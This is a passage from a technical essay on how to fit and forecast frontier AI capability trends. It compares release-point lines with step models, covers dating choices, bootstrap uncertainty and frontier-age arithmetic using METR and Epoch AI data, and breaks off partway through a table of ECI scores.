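The effect on a fitted line is milder. Leaving out a recent model well above the line makes it flatter, but leaving out a model on the line hardly changes it. These gaps are not random, because METR gives priority to evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests models for research or out of curiosity. Its policy is to publish a model's horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, so the newest models are especially likely to be missing. A forecaster who sees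 no new record on METR's chart should check whether METR has measured the latest releases before concluding that progress has slowed.

### Which date to use

A developer finishes training a model, starts using it internally, announces it, and may offer it to selected customers before releasing it to the public. These steps can be months apart. Kwa and colleagues define the release date as the date the company first publicly announced the model. They also ran a set of robustness checks, including one that used estimated training dates, and found their results largely unchanged across the set.

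If every model took the same time to get from training to release, the choice between internal and release dates would move the line sideways without changing its slope. A changing delay affects the slope. If the gap between internal use and release grew from one month to three over two years, the capability gain that took 24 months by release date would have taken 22 months by internal date, so the internal trend would be about 9% steeper.

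Two of METR's early points have a different dating problem. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so Kwa and colleagues tested later replacements that OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the replacements were better than the originals, those early points are too high and the estimated doubling time is too long.

In spring 2025, after METR measured o3, people argued online about which date to use for a model. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. One commenter objected that release dates are partly arbitrary, and imagined that METR had tested o3 in December. The commenter put o1's time horizon at 40 minutes in September and o3's at 90 minutes 98 days later. Extending that growth implied a horizon of about 4.6 hours by early May 2025, and no public model came close. On this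 reasoning, AI progress looked ahead of schedule or behind it depending on when OpenAI let METR run its tests.

Part of the calculation was wrong, because o1-preview came out in September and the full o1 in December. The replies focused on the more basic problem that the commenter had drawn a trend through two points. One reply accepted that release timing varies, and said the trend would not predict dates to within six months anyway. Another, from someone who had worked on the regression, listed other things that can shift a single point: a company may delay a launch, a model may work poorly with METR's test setup, or a firm barely at the frontier may release a slightly better model just before the leader releases a much better one. These differences tend to average out over many models.

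That reply also defended the choice of dates, describing them as public release dates and agreeing that announcement dates would be more arbitrary. However, the paper defines release as the first public announcement. The two dates are the same or close for many models, but four months apart for o3. A further reply noted that the December o3 seemed to be a different model from the o3 that METR tested in April, in which case METR could not have measured the later model in December. The original commenter later withdrew part of the objection after finding that o3 was roughly on trend when GPT-2 and GPT-3 were left out.

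Release delays matter a lot for short-term forecasts but little for the long-run slope. In a series of 12 evenly spaced models over the six years from GPT-2 to o3, dating the last one four months earlier would shorten a 207-day doubling time to about 203 days. But fitting a line to many models only averages out delays that vary at random. If companies start to hold their best models back for longer, every recent point shifts later, and adding more models doesn't help.

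Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to pick a date. Its date would be 24 February 2026 in a fit based on internal use and 7 April in one based on announcements. It would have no date in a fit that requires general public access, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. In the example of ten models over two years, moving the newest one from 7 April to 24 February shortens the doubling time from 90 to 88 days. With five models over one year, it shortens to 83 days.

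The model also changed after its announcement. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training, which performed better on its cyber tests. This checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one of which no earlier model had solved. A chart with one point per model name must either plot the later version's score at the earlier version's date or omit the improvement.

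A model that a company never releases does not appear on a chart of release points. If a developer shelves a finished model because it fails internal safety tests, the model's capabilities enter the data only when a successor that has them is released. If safety problems become more common as models get stronger, the models that companies hold back will often be their best ones, and a line through public releases would fall increasingly behind what the companies have internally.

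## Step models that give every day equal weight

A step model fits the trend to the frontier itself. It has a value for every day, including days when nobody released anything. Write S(t) for the score of the latest record release on day t. Fitting a trend to S(t) takes four steps:

1. Sort the releases by date.
2. Keep the record releases and discard the rest.
3. Give each day the score of the latest record release up to that day.
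4. Fit a least-squares line to the daily scores.

For time horizons, the forecaster takes logarithms before step 4. If the daily scores cover a window from 0 to W, the slope is very nearly

b = (12 / W³) ∫₀ᵂ (t − W/2) S(t) dt

and the line passes through the average score at the middle of the window.

Over months 0 to 30, the best score in the toy series starts at 100 and rises by 6 points every six months, reaching 124 at month 24. The step line passes through the average score of 112 at month 15, the middle of the window, and rises by 0.96 points a month. It therefore reaches 133 at 15 + 21/0.96, or month 36.9. The release-point line rises by 1.00 point a month and reaches 133 in month 33.

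About three months of the difference come from the time each model spends in the lead before the next one arrives. The lower slope adds the other 0.9 months. The slope is low because scores don't rise within a flat period, an effect that shrinks as the window covers more releases. With ten flat periods instead of five, the slope would be 0.99.

The first model to score at least 133 is released in month 36, and the step line's date for 133 is much closer to that than the release-point line's. But the same model is also the first to reach every other score above 130, up to its own score of 136. For scores in that range, the step line gives dates from month 33.8 to month 40. On average, its dates are 0.9 months late, while the release-point line's are three months early.

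### Weight and level

Forecasters who move from release points to a step model usually make two changes. They weight each day equally instead of each release, and they hold the level flat between releases. Instead of holding the level flat, they could *interpolate*, drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading the daily values off it.

Using the best score so far and giving every day equal weight are separate choices. For example, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the best score so far on each of five benchmarks, with only 7 to 10 points per benchmark and no daily weights.

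| Weight | Level between releases | Toy series reaches 133 | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release counts once | None needed, as the fit uses release days only | Month 33 | Release score |
| Each release counts once, spread over its days in the lead | Flat | Month 36.9 | Best available score, when one long lead should not dominate |
| Each day counts once | Flat | Month 36.9 | Best available score on a typical day, and a rough first-crossing date |
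| Each day counts once | Interpolated | Month 33 | Release score, when bunched releases should not dominate |

Spreading each release's weight over an interpolated gap also gives month 33. None of these fits estimates the internal date directly. If capability rises smoothly during development, a forecaster can reasonably start with an interpolated line and subtract the internal lead. If it rises in jumps, the forecaster should subtract the lead from a first-crossing date instead.

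Changing only the weight doesn't affect the dates for the toy series, because its gaps are equal, but it matters a lot in the ECI data. GPT-4 led for 352 of the 1,267 days from its release to 1 September 2026, so it supplies 28% of the daily values but only one of the 18 release points. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days in spring 2025 and supplies about 1% of the daily values.

Weighting every day equally makes a fit less sensitive to near ties for the record. In the scores that Epoch AI used in early July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 0.29 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro and so did not set a record. By September, revised scores put it 0.77 points ahead. The revision adds a data point at the end of a release-point fit, where leverage is highest, but in a step model it changes only the last few months of daily values, by about one score point.

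### Epoch AI's four versions of the data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared each of four capability measures in four ways:

- *SOTA on release*: one point for each record release.
- *Named releases*: one point for each main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- *Daily max*: the best score so far, carried forward each day. This is the step model.
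- *Daily interpolated*: daily values on straight lines between consecutive records.

Epoch AI added the interpolated version because more frequent releases can look like faster progress when scores are carried forward. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each version by unweighted least squares. Its broad conclusions about acceleration held in all four.

Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting each one to the early part of the data and measuring its errors on later data. It then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after the fitted data.

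For the two versions with one point per release, Epoch AI averaged these errors over the releases in each window and, separately, over days, interpolating the actual scores between releases. The daily average stops a month with five releases from counting five times as much as a month with one.

Which fit looks better can depend on how they are scored. Suppose a forecaster fits both lines to the toy series at month 30 and checks them against the following year. At the releases in months 36 and 42, the release-point line is exactly right and the step line is about four points too low. Against the best score available on each day, the release-point line has a root mean square error of 3.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the step line.

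Epoch AI's daily scoring would not reverse the ranking in this way. It interpolates the actual scores, so the release-point line would still have no error in the toy series. Epoch AI also ranked curves separately within each version of the data, so it did not compare errors measured against different targets.

### The newest model and the current gap

A model released on the last day of the window has almost no weight in a step model. If the month-30 model in the toy series scores 136 instead of 130, the date when the release-point line reaches 160 immediately moves 6.5 months earlier, while the step line's date doesn't move at all. After a month, the higher score has moved the step line's date about two months earlier, and after six months, almost seven months earlier.

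This delay is useful if the new score is a measurement error that someone soon corrects, but if the model is the start of a faster trend, the fit will be slow to show it.

The step line's forecast also depends on when in the release cycle the forecaster fits it. If the toy series continues as expected, the step line reaches 160 at month 65 when fitted at month 30, at month 63.3 when fitted at month 33, and at month 64.3 when fitted at month 36. The release-point line reaches 160 at month 60 in all three cases. A forecaster can reduce this variation by ending the window just before a record release, but must then discard the days since the latest record.

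Interpolation has a different problem at the end of the data, because it needs a next record to draw a line to. In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the latest record, set on 9 June, so an interpolated series has to stop there or rely on a guess about the next model.

The missing endpoint can also spoil a test on past data. Interpolating between the ECI scores of o1-mini and o1 gives 139.8 for 1 November 2024. A forecaster on that day could not have known this figure, because it depends on o1, which came out more than six weeks later. A fair test must recalculate the interpolated values at each cutoff, using only the records set by then.

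Carrying scores forward, which statisticians call "last observation carried forward", can mislead a forecaster who compares two series. *Scalable Linear Causal Inference for Irregularly Sampled Time Series* (2016) found that it can make a frequently sampled series appear to drive a less frequently sampled one, even when both move at the same time. If two companies made identical progress internally, but one released a model every month and the other every six months, the first would seem to lead on a step chart.

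### Why ordinary standard errors are too small

The 30 months of the toy series contain about 913 days but only five different scores. Standard regression software treats the daily values as 913 independent observations and gives a 95% interval of 0.947 to 0.973 for the slope. That interval excludes 1.00, the rate at which the toy models improve. Using hourly values would make the interval almost five times narrower without adding any information.

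Scores contain measurement error, and a step model repeats each AI model's error on every day that AI model holds the record. If o1's ECI score is a point too high, more than three months of daily values are also a point too high. The period from 12 September 2024 to 1 September 2026 has 719 days but only 13 record-setting models. If each model's error affects all its days equally, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of roughly √(719/13), or about seven.

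The same problem affects the choice of curve. Krakauer chose between curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, an S-shaped curve beat a straight line by only 1.1 AIC units, based on seven points. Copying those seven scores onto a thousand days would multiply the fit term by more than a hundred and leave the penalty unchanged. A curve that fits slightly better could then appear better by hundreds of units.

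An ordinary bootstrap that redraws individual days does not solve the problem, because redrawing residuals one at a time destroys the dependence between them (*A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane*, 2019). *Stationary Bootstrap* (2021) tested the ordinary method on a simulated series correlated over time. The squared standard error was wrong by about a factor of ten, and intervals meant to contain the true value 68% of the time did so far less often.

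A *block bootstrap* resamples stretches of consecutive days instead. The forecaster fits the line, calculates each day's residual, and draws blocks of consecutive residuals at random with replacement. The forecaster then joins the blocks end to end, adds them to the fitted line to make a new series, and refits the line to that series. The spread of slopes over many repetitions measures the uncertainty in the slope.

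The blocks need to be longer than a typical release gap. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for ozone measurements, sets the block length to the fourth root of the number of observations. For 719 days, that gives blocks of about five days, which is far too short for a series in which one model's error lasts for weeks. The average gap between records since September 2024 is 53 days.

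Another option is to choose the block length by simulation. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) generated artificial temperature data with a straight trend and realistic correlated errors, then counted how often a test wrongly found acceleration. The intended rate was 5%. The actual rate was 9.4 to 10.9% when the test made too little allowance for correlation, and 5.9 to 6.4% with ten-month blocks. Longer blocks helped little. A capability forecaster could do the same with simulated releases, and should choose a block length before looking at the real result.

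The basic block bootstrap also gives too little weight to the ends of the series, as *CovEsts* (2026) notes. With 72-day blocks, a day in the middle falls in 72 possible blocks and the last day in only one. This is awkward for a capability trend, where the newest results matter most. A circular version corrects the weighting by joining the end of the series to the beginning.

No version is reliable in every setting. *Mathematical modelling European temperature data* (2018) simulated series of 23,360 correlated values and found that the block bootstrap was too cautious about extreme outcomes, while a method that assumed the values were independent was too confident.

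Redrawing whole releases is simpler, but it tends to lower the frontier, because a random redraw usually leaves out some of the records and a frontier rebuilt from the rest can't be higher than the original. Including releases that did not set records makes the drop smaller. Without o1, for instance, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would all have set records in early 2025, and by late February the frontier would have been only 0.9 points lower. Redrawing each record together with its days in the lead avoids rebuilding the frontier.

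Epoch AI used a related check when it ranked curves. For data with one point per release, it dropped each release in turn, and for daily data it dropped each contiguous block of 10% of the days. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI's ECI data starts in March 2022, so each block covers about five months, which is long enough to remove several recent records at once, whereas dropping a single day would have had almost no effect. The check does not produce a confidence interval, and Epoch AI describes it as approximate.

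Some windows contain too little information for any of these methods. *SiZer for time series* (2007) adjusts the number of observations for their correlation and runs no test where the adjusted number is below five. At the recent pace, six months of ECI data contain only three or four records, however many daily values the forecaster creates from them.

### What a period without a record means

The main argument for a step model is that a long wait for a new record is evidence about progress, and a release-point line leaves that evidence out. Suppose the toy series stops after month 30 and no model beats 130 for a year. The release-point line still reaches 160 in month 60. The pause moves the date when the step line reaches 160 from month 65 to month 70, and lowers the line's slope from 0.96 to 0.87.

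By 1 September 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 had held the ECI record for 84 days. Two of the previous 12 gaps between records had been longer. If records arrive at random, with an average gap of 53 days, the chance of waiting at least 84 days is about 20%. If the pace had halved, the chance would be about 45%. A wait this long is therefore a little over twice as likely under the halved pace, so it is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

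Near ties also make the length of a wait uncertain. On 8 July 2026, a forecaster using Epoch AI's scores at the time would have counted 76 days since GPT-5.5 Pro set the last record. Under the revised scores, Claude Fable 5 set a record in June, so the wait was only 29 days.

Critics reply that companies decide when to release models, so a flat frontier may be weak evidence about capability. For example, o1 led for three months, the longest lead since GPT-4's, but OpenAI had already announced o3 for nearly all of that time, though perhaps not the version it later released.

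A step model fitted to Epoch AI's ECI table also misses whatever Claude Mythos Preview added to the frontier, because the table has no score for it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were using the model to find and fix software bugs before its public release. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

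Forecasters can partly separate the two explanations by checking what companies released during the wait. During GPT-4's year in the lead, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.9, compared with GPT-4's 126.2. These scores are good evidence that rivals' released models were well behind, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI had internally.

A lack of releases only partly explains why the frontier stayed flat in the summer of 2026, because two models released in July came close to the record. Both product lines also kept improving. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.4 points more than the standard GPT-5.5 had 77 days earlier, and Claude Opus 5 scored 3.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.8 had 57 days earlier. These gains correspond to about 11 and 25 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier trend.

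A third possible cause of a flat period on METR's chart is that METR measures some models late or not at all. Until METR measures a better model, a step model counts each day as evidence that nothing better was available.

An unusually high record will also tend to last longer, even if progress stays steady. GPT-4 was so far above the non-reasoning trend that the trend took about six months to reach its level. Statisticians who study records therefore look at how long they last as well as how high they are. Medford and Vaupel (2019) did this for the longest human lives in *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*. The record then, 122 years and 164 days, had stood for more than 20 years.

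Methods developed for sports records can use quiet periods without treating each day as a new measurement. Smith (1988), in *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood*, adapted tools for *censored data*, where the analyst knows only that a value lies above or below some limit. A year without a record shows that the year's best performance fell short of the record, though not by how much. For scores where higher is better, a simple version chooses the trend that makes this product as large as possible:

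L = Π f(y_t) × Π F(R_t)

The first product covers periods with a new record, and f(y_t) is the probability density of the record score y_t. The second covers the other periods, and F(R_t) is the probability that the period's best score is at or below the standing record R_t. Smith found that the mile record had improved steadily since 1931, while the marathon record had improved steadily until 1965 and only slightly afterwards.

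When applied to AI, the method gives a month without a new record more influence if the trend made a record more likely. Epoch AI's trend line was at 163.7 on 24 July 2026, and record scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. A release on that line would have about a 15% chance of failing to beat the record of 162.48. The true chance is higher because the line describes record-setting models rather than ordinary releases.

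Athletes race every year, but AI companies may go a month without launching a leading model. To avoid mistaking a lack of attempts for a lack of progress, a forecaster could include only periods in which a leading company released a model.

In *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records*, Terpstra models the chance that a record is broken separately from the size of the improvement. Simulating both gives first-crossing dates directly. In the ECI data, from o1-mini's record through 9 June 2026, models set 12 more records, each adding 2.15 points on average. That is 14.9 points a year over those 635 days. Including the next 84 days, which had no new record, lowers the estimate to 13.1.

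## Why the two fits are offset in time

In the toy series, the step line lags by almost four months, mostly because on a typical day the leading model has already been out for some time.

Suppose every model scores exactly a + bt on its release date t, and a new model arrives every D months. Let A be the *age* of the frontier, meaning the time since the latest record release. The leading model's score is the value the line had A months ago, so

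S(t) = a + b(t − A)

and the frontier is bA below the line. The age is zero on each release day and rises steadily to D just before the next one. It therefore averages D/2, and the frontier averages bD/2 below the line. The line takes D/2 to climb that far, so a trend with the same slope fitted to the frontier reaches every score D/2 later. With gaps of six months and a rise of one point a month, the frontier averages three points below the line, which is a delay of three months.

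The delay depends on the gaps between releases, not on the pace of progress. If the toy models improved twice as fast but still arrived every six months, the frontier would average six points below the line, and the delay would still be three months.

The rest of the difference comes from the step line's slope. A least-squares slope is the covariance of date and score (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the dates. Take a window of n complete steps, with length W = nD, and split each date into the midpoint of its step and the distance from that midpoint. The dates have a variance of n²D²/12, and D²/12 of this comes from the distances within steps. The score doesn't change within a step, so those distances add nothing to the covariance, which is b(n²D²/12 − D²/12). Dividing by the variance of the dates gives

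slope = b(1 − 1/n²)

With five steps, this is the toy series' slope of 0.96. If the release-point line reaches some score at time t, counted from the start of the window, the step line reaches it later by

D/2 + (t − W/2 + D/2) / (n² − 1)

For a score of 133, the offset is 3 + 21/24, or 3.9 months. For a score of 160, which the release-point line reaches in month 60, it is 3 + 48/24, or 5 months. The second term grows as the forecast extends further ahead and shrinks quickly as the window covers more steps. With ten steps instead of five, the offset is 3.6 months for a score that the release-point line reaches 30 months after the window ends.

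### Why long gaps count more

Because real release gaps vary in length, the average age is longer than half the average gap. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (2020) illustrates the same effect with buses that come six minutes apart on average. A passenger who turns up without checking the timetable waits three minutes on average if the buses are evenly spaced, and longer if they aren't.

Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 10 minutes. The average gap is still six minutes, but ten of every twelve minutes fall within a long gap. The passenger has a 5/6 chance of arriving in a long gap, where the average wait is five minutes, and a 1/6 chance of arriving in a short one, where it is one minute. The overall average wait is 4.3 minutes. Mathematicians call this the *inspection paradox*. Passengers are more likely to arrive during long gaps and also wait longer when they do.

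The Japanese physicist Torahiko Terada noticed the effect in Tokyo's trams. *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (Masuda and Hiraoka, 2020) translates his essay and reproduces his observations. On the evening of 19 June 1922, Terada timed 20 southbound trams at one spot. They came 100 seconds apart on average, but single gaps ranged from 12 seconds to almost five minutes. Someone arriving at a random moment between the first tram and the last would have waited 75 seconds on average, compared with 50 if the trams had been evenly spaced.

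The mean age of the frontier follows the same arithmetic. On a graph of age against time, each gap makes a triangle that rises from zero to D, with an area of D²/2. The average height of the graph is the total area divided by the total time. LibreTexts' *Renewal-Reward Processes and Time-Averages* derives the result for a long series of gaps:

mean age = E[D²] / (2E[D])

where E means the average over gaps. Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, write it in a form that separates the length of the gaps from their variability:

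mean age = (mean gap / 2) × (1 + CV²)

CV is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. All the patterns below have an average gap of six months.

| Pattern of gaps | CV | Mean age |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 0 | 3 months |
| Alternating 2 and 10 months | 0.67 | 4.3 months |
| Random, with a constant chance of a release each day | 1 | 6 months |
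| Nine gaps of 1 month, then one of 51 months | 2.5 | 21.8 months |

In the third pattern, the gaps between releases are exponentially distributed. The chance of a release tomorrow is the same whether the last one came yesterday or a year ago, so the average wait from any day equals the mean gap. The average time since the last release also equals the mean gap.

### The wait for the next release

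The same formula gives the average wait from the date the line reaches a threshold to the first release at or above it. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) explains this symmetry for buses. A passenger who arrives at random is equally likely to arrive at any point within a gap, so the average time since the last bus equals the average time until the next one.

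For AI scores, there is also a geometric argument, in which the frontier is a staircase beneath the line. The vertical distance between them on any day is the shortfall of the best available score. The horizontal distance at any score is the wait from when the line reaches that score to when a model first does. The average of each distance comes from the same area between the staircase and the line, so the average wait equals the average shortfall divided by b. This holds even if scores scatter around the line, provided that area above the line counts as negative and the series is long enough for its ends not to matter.

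In the toy series, the line rises from 130 to 136 between months 30 and 36. The month-36 model is the first to reach any of these scores above 130, so the wait ranges from zero to six months and averages three.

### The age of the ECI frontier

The records in Epoch AI's data give very different mean ages before and after the first reasoning models.

| Period | Gaps | Mean gap | CV | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
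| GPT-4 to o1-mini (March 2023 to September 2024) | 5 | 110 days | 1.12 | 123 days |
| o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 (September 2024 to June 2026) | 12 | 53 days | 0.48 | 32 days |

In the first period, the frontier model's mean age was 123 days, which was longer than the mean gap between frontier releases. This happens whenever the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps is above 1. GPT-4's 352 days in the lead account for 113 of the 123 days. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1-mini, the mean age was only 29 days.

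At 14 points a year, a mean age of 32 days corresponds to a shortfall of about 1.2 ECI points. For time horizons, the shortfall is a ratio. If METR's frontier had the same mean age and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the longest available horizon would average almost 20% below the line.

A lead seems to last longer when you count days instead of models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, counting each model once. But for a day picked at random between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, the leading model's total time in the lead averages 149 days, because GPT-4 led on so many of those days.

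The wait for the next record also varied a lot around its average. From a random day in the second period, there was an even chance of a new record within 28 days and about a one in ten chance of waiting more than 68 days.

Mean age is sensitive to near ties. A GPT-4 Turbo version that Epoch AI dates to 25 January 2024 scored 125.98, 0.21 points below GPT-4. If it had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have held the record for five weeks, and the first period's mean age would have fallen from 123 days to 103, even though the best available score would have risen by only about 0.1 points.

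### Strong models stay in the lead for longer

The formula for the average shortfall assumes that models score exactly on the line, which was far from true in the first period. With a mean age of 123 days and the line's unrounded slope of 6.4 points a year, the formula puts the frontier an average of 2.16 points below the line. The actual average was 0.74 points below, equivalent to a delay of 42 days.

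GPT-4's large positive residual explains the difference. To allow for this, the forecaster has to subtract the leaders' residuals:

average shortfall = b × mean age − average residual of the leading model

Each residual is weighted by the number of days its model led. The weighted average for the first period is 1.42 points, and 2.16 − 1.42 gives the observed 0.74. The weighted average is positive because models far above the trend tend to lead for longer.

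The correction is small in the second period. The frontier averaged 1.1 points below the line, a shortfall equal to a delay of 28 days, compared with a mean age of 32 days. A forecaster who has the data can measure the shortfall directly. This measurement accounts for the residuals and barely changes when two models nearly tie.

### Companies that wait for a large enough gain

A company can take its model's score into account when choosing a release date, whereas a bus passenger arrives independently of the timetable. For example, the company might hold back a new model until the model beats the current leader by a worthwhile margin.

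Suppose gaps alternate between 2 and 10 months, but each new model scores six points more than the last. The mean age is still 4.3 months, but the models that lead for ten months are now two points above the trend line, and those that lead for two months are two points below. Subtracting these residuals, weighted by time in the lead, leaves the frontier an average of three points below the line, which is a delay of three months. This is half the mean gap, the same as for evenly spaced releases. Long gaps no longer add extra delay because they result from slow progress, which the line already reflects.

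The measured delays of 42 and 28 days are closer to half the mean gap (55 and 26 days) than to the mean age (123 and 32 days). A minimum-gain rule would produce this pattern, but the pattern is only weak evidence for such a rule, because any unusually strong model tends to stay in the lead longer. The sizes of the gains count against a strict rule. Records beat the previous best by between 0.29 and 6.64 points, and the smallest gain was OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro over its own GPT-5.

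Companies could also time their releases around the threshold itself. If a developer released a model as soon as it passed a well-known score, there would be almost no wait for the first crossing. If passing the score brought expensive legal duties, the developer might postpone the release, and the wait would be longer than the formula gives. A forecaster who expects either response should not treat the threshold as a random point between releases.

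### Scatter around the line

Scatter can change a single crossing date by much more than the average offset. In the toy series, the trend line reaches 133 in month 33, and the month-36 model should be the first to score that high. If the month-30 model scores 134 instead of 130, the first crossing comes in month 30, three months before the line reaches 133. If the month-30 model is on trend but the month-36 model scores only 132, the first crossing comes in month 42, nine months after the line reaches 133.

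For 9 June 2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model runs from 158.91 to 166.90, around a central value of 161.95. At the line's slope, the bottom of the interval is 78 days of progress behind the line and the top is 128 days ahead. The average four-week delay is small by comparison.

Models reached about a fifth of the possible thresholds between o1-mini's score and Claude Fable 5's before the line did. Most of these early crossings were by OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro, because each scored more than a point above the line at release.

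Scatter has less effect on the average wait. In the ECI data, its standard deviation is a little over half the typical gain between records. If the toy series had normally distributed scatter in the same proportion, the average wait would fall from 3 months to about 2.8. The average falls because a model that scores above the trend can cross a threshold early, while one that scores below it doesn't lower the best available score.

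### Gaps that don't stay the same

The mean age of a past frontier can be calculated from the observed gaps alone. It predicts future waits only if the pattern of gaps continues, and LibreTexts' derivation assumes that every gap is an independent draw from the same distribution.

The ECI gaps do not look stable. Within the second period, the mean age was 39 days over the first six gaps and 22 days over the last six. Claude Fable 5 then held the record for at least 84 days, and that gap was still open on 1 September 2026. Including those days raises the mean age for the period since o1-mini to 34 days. At the start of Claude Fable 5's lead, a forecaster using only the last six gaps would have expected an average wait of about three weeks, but the lead lasted at least 12 weeks. Shrinking gaps would also change the step line's slope.

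### Which way the line errs

The release-point line has a different error for each of the four forecasting questions. The error sizes below come from the ECI data for September 2024 to June 2026.

| Question | Average error of the release-point line |
|---|---|
| Release score | None for record-setting models, but too high for ordinary releases |
| Best available score | Too high, by 1.1 points |
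| First-crossing date | Too early, by about four weeks |
| Internal date | Too early if developers hold models for less than about four weeks before release, and too late if they hold them for longer |

The average doesn't show how large the errors in the first-crossing date are, because they run in both directions. The non-reasoning line reached 126.3, just above GPT-4's score, 164 days before any model did. The reasoning line reached o3's score on about 21 May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o3.

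The internal date depends on two delays with opposite effects. A developer's next model reaches the threshold some time after the line does, but the developer has that model before the public does. If capability also rises in jumps inside companies, the line's average error is the difference between the wait for a release and the internal lead. With a four-week wait and Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate of a 1.2-month lead, the line is a little over a week late. In the first period, when the average wait was 42 days, the same lead would have made the line slightly early.

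If capability instead rises smoothly during development, the internal trend is the public trend shifted earlier by the full lead. The line is then 1.2 months late for every threshold, regardless of how often companies release models.

In individual cases, the line can reach a score long after a company has a model that achieves it. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's announcement of o3 to 20 December 2024. If that version was as capable as the one OpenAI later released, OpenAI had a model with that score at least five months before the line reached it. Companies can give selected partners access to a model without releasing it publicly, so a date based on public releases would also have been late for anyone tracking what Anthropic's partners could do with Claude Mythos Preview.

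## How changes in release frequency alter the comparison

In the toy series, a new model arrives every six months, and the step line rises a little more slowly than the models improve. If releases become more frequent, the step line can rise faster than the models improve. Suppose the gaps between releases shrink from eight months to four over the same 30 months, and every model's score still falls exactly on the one-point-a-month line.

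| Gaps between releases, in months | Release-point line, points a month | Step line, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The release-point line is the same in all three cases because every model lies on it. The step line changes because the frontier's lag behind the release-point line changes. The leading model is four months old on average during an eight-month gap and two months old during a four-month gap. The frontier therefore averages four points below the release-point line at the start of the window and two points below it at the end. The step fit counts this two-point narrowing as extra progress.

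If the gaps shrink steadily from D₀ to D₁ over a window of length W with n steps, and the models improve at a rate b, the step line's slope is roughly

b × (1 + (D₀ − D₁) / 2W − 1/n²)

For gaps of eight to four months, this gives 1.03, as in the table. The second term is the frequency effect, and the third is the small loss from flat steps derived in the previous section.

The frontier can't keep catching up to the line, because its lag can't fall below zero. With four-month gaps, the toy frontier averages two points below the line, so even continuous releases could add only two more points. But a forecaster who extends the step line assumes that the lag will keep shrinking at the same pace. In the toy example with shrinking gaps, the step line overtakes the release-point line in month 119. From then on, the extended step line gives a best available score higher than a new model would get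 on its release day.

Epoch AI added its interpolated version of the data to address this problem. A straight line drawn from each record to the next has no lag, so the interpolated slope is 1.00 in all three toy cases.

Release frequency can also affect the line fitted to release points, but only if the pace of progress changes. Suppose models improve by half a point a month for two years and then by one point a month for two more. With a release every six months throughout, the fitted slope is 0.75 points a month. If companies switch to a release every two months when progress speeds up, more of the points come from the recent period and the slope rises to 0.77. The slope of a line fitted to daily interpolated scores stays at 0.75.

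### How often the record has changed hands

By Epoch AI's count in July 2026, the four longest leads on the ECI all began before 2025. The September data show the same change when the records are grouped by year.

| Year the lead began | Records | Average time in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 352 days |
| 2024 | 6 | 66 days |
| 2025 | 7 | 44 days |
| 2026, to 1 September | 4 | At least 52 days |

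Leads became much shorter up to 2025 but not in 2026, because Claude Fable 5 led all summer. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes at the top.

Releases of all kinds have sped up more consistently than record-setting ones. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship models released by seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of the fall came from more companies releasing models. Individual companies also sped up, but none released models nearly that often. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days to 55 and then 29, and OpenAI's from 103 to 52 and then 35. The count comes from a personal newsletter and is incomplete. It lists no frontier language model from Meta after April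 2025, although Epoch AI's table includes Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026.

Between 2025 and 2026 the average time between flagship releases fell by almost half, while the average lead grew. A release that doesn't beat the leader has no effect on a step model, so a forecaster who wants to know whether more frequent releases are steepening a step fit should look at the time between records rather than the time between releases.

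Segreto also attributes part of the recent speed-up to companies' one-time switch from saving improvements for an annual flagship to shipping smaller updates. Dividing the same progress into more steps reduces the frontier's lag when companies make the switch, but it doesn't by itself make the models improve faster afterwards.

### Two fits to the ECI records

The ECI records since the first reasoning models are a good test of how much this matters. The table lists each model's release date in days after 12 September 2024, along with its scores in the July 2026 and 1 September 2026 data.

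| Model | Day | July score | September score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0 | 136.6 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 96 | 142.7 | 142.7 |
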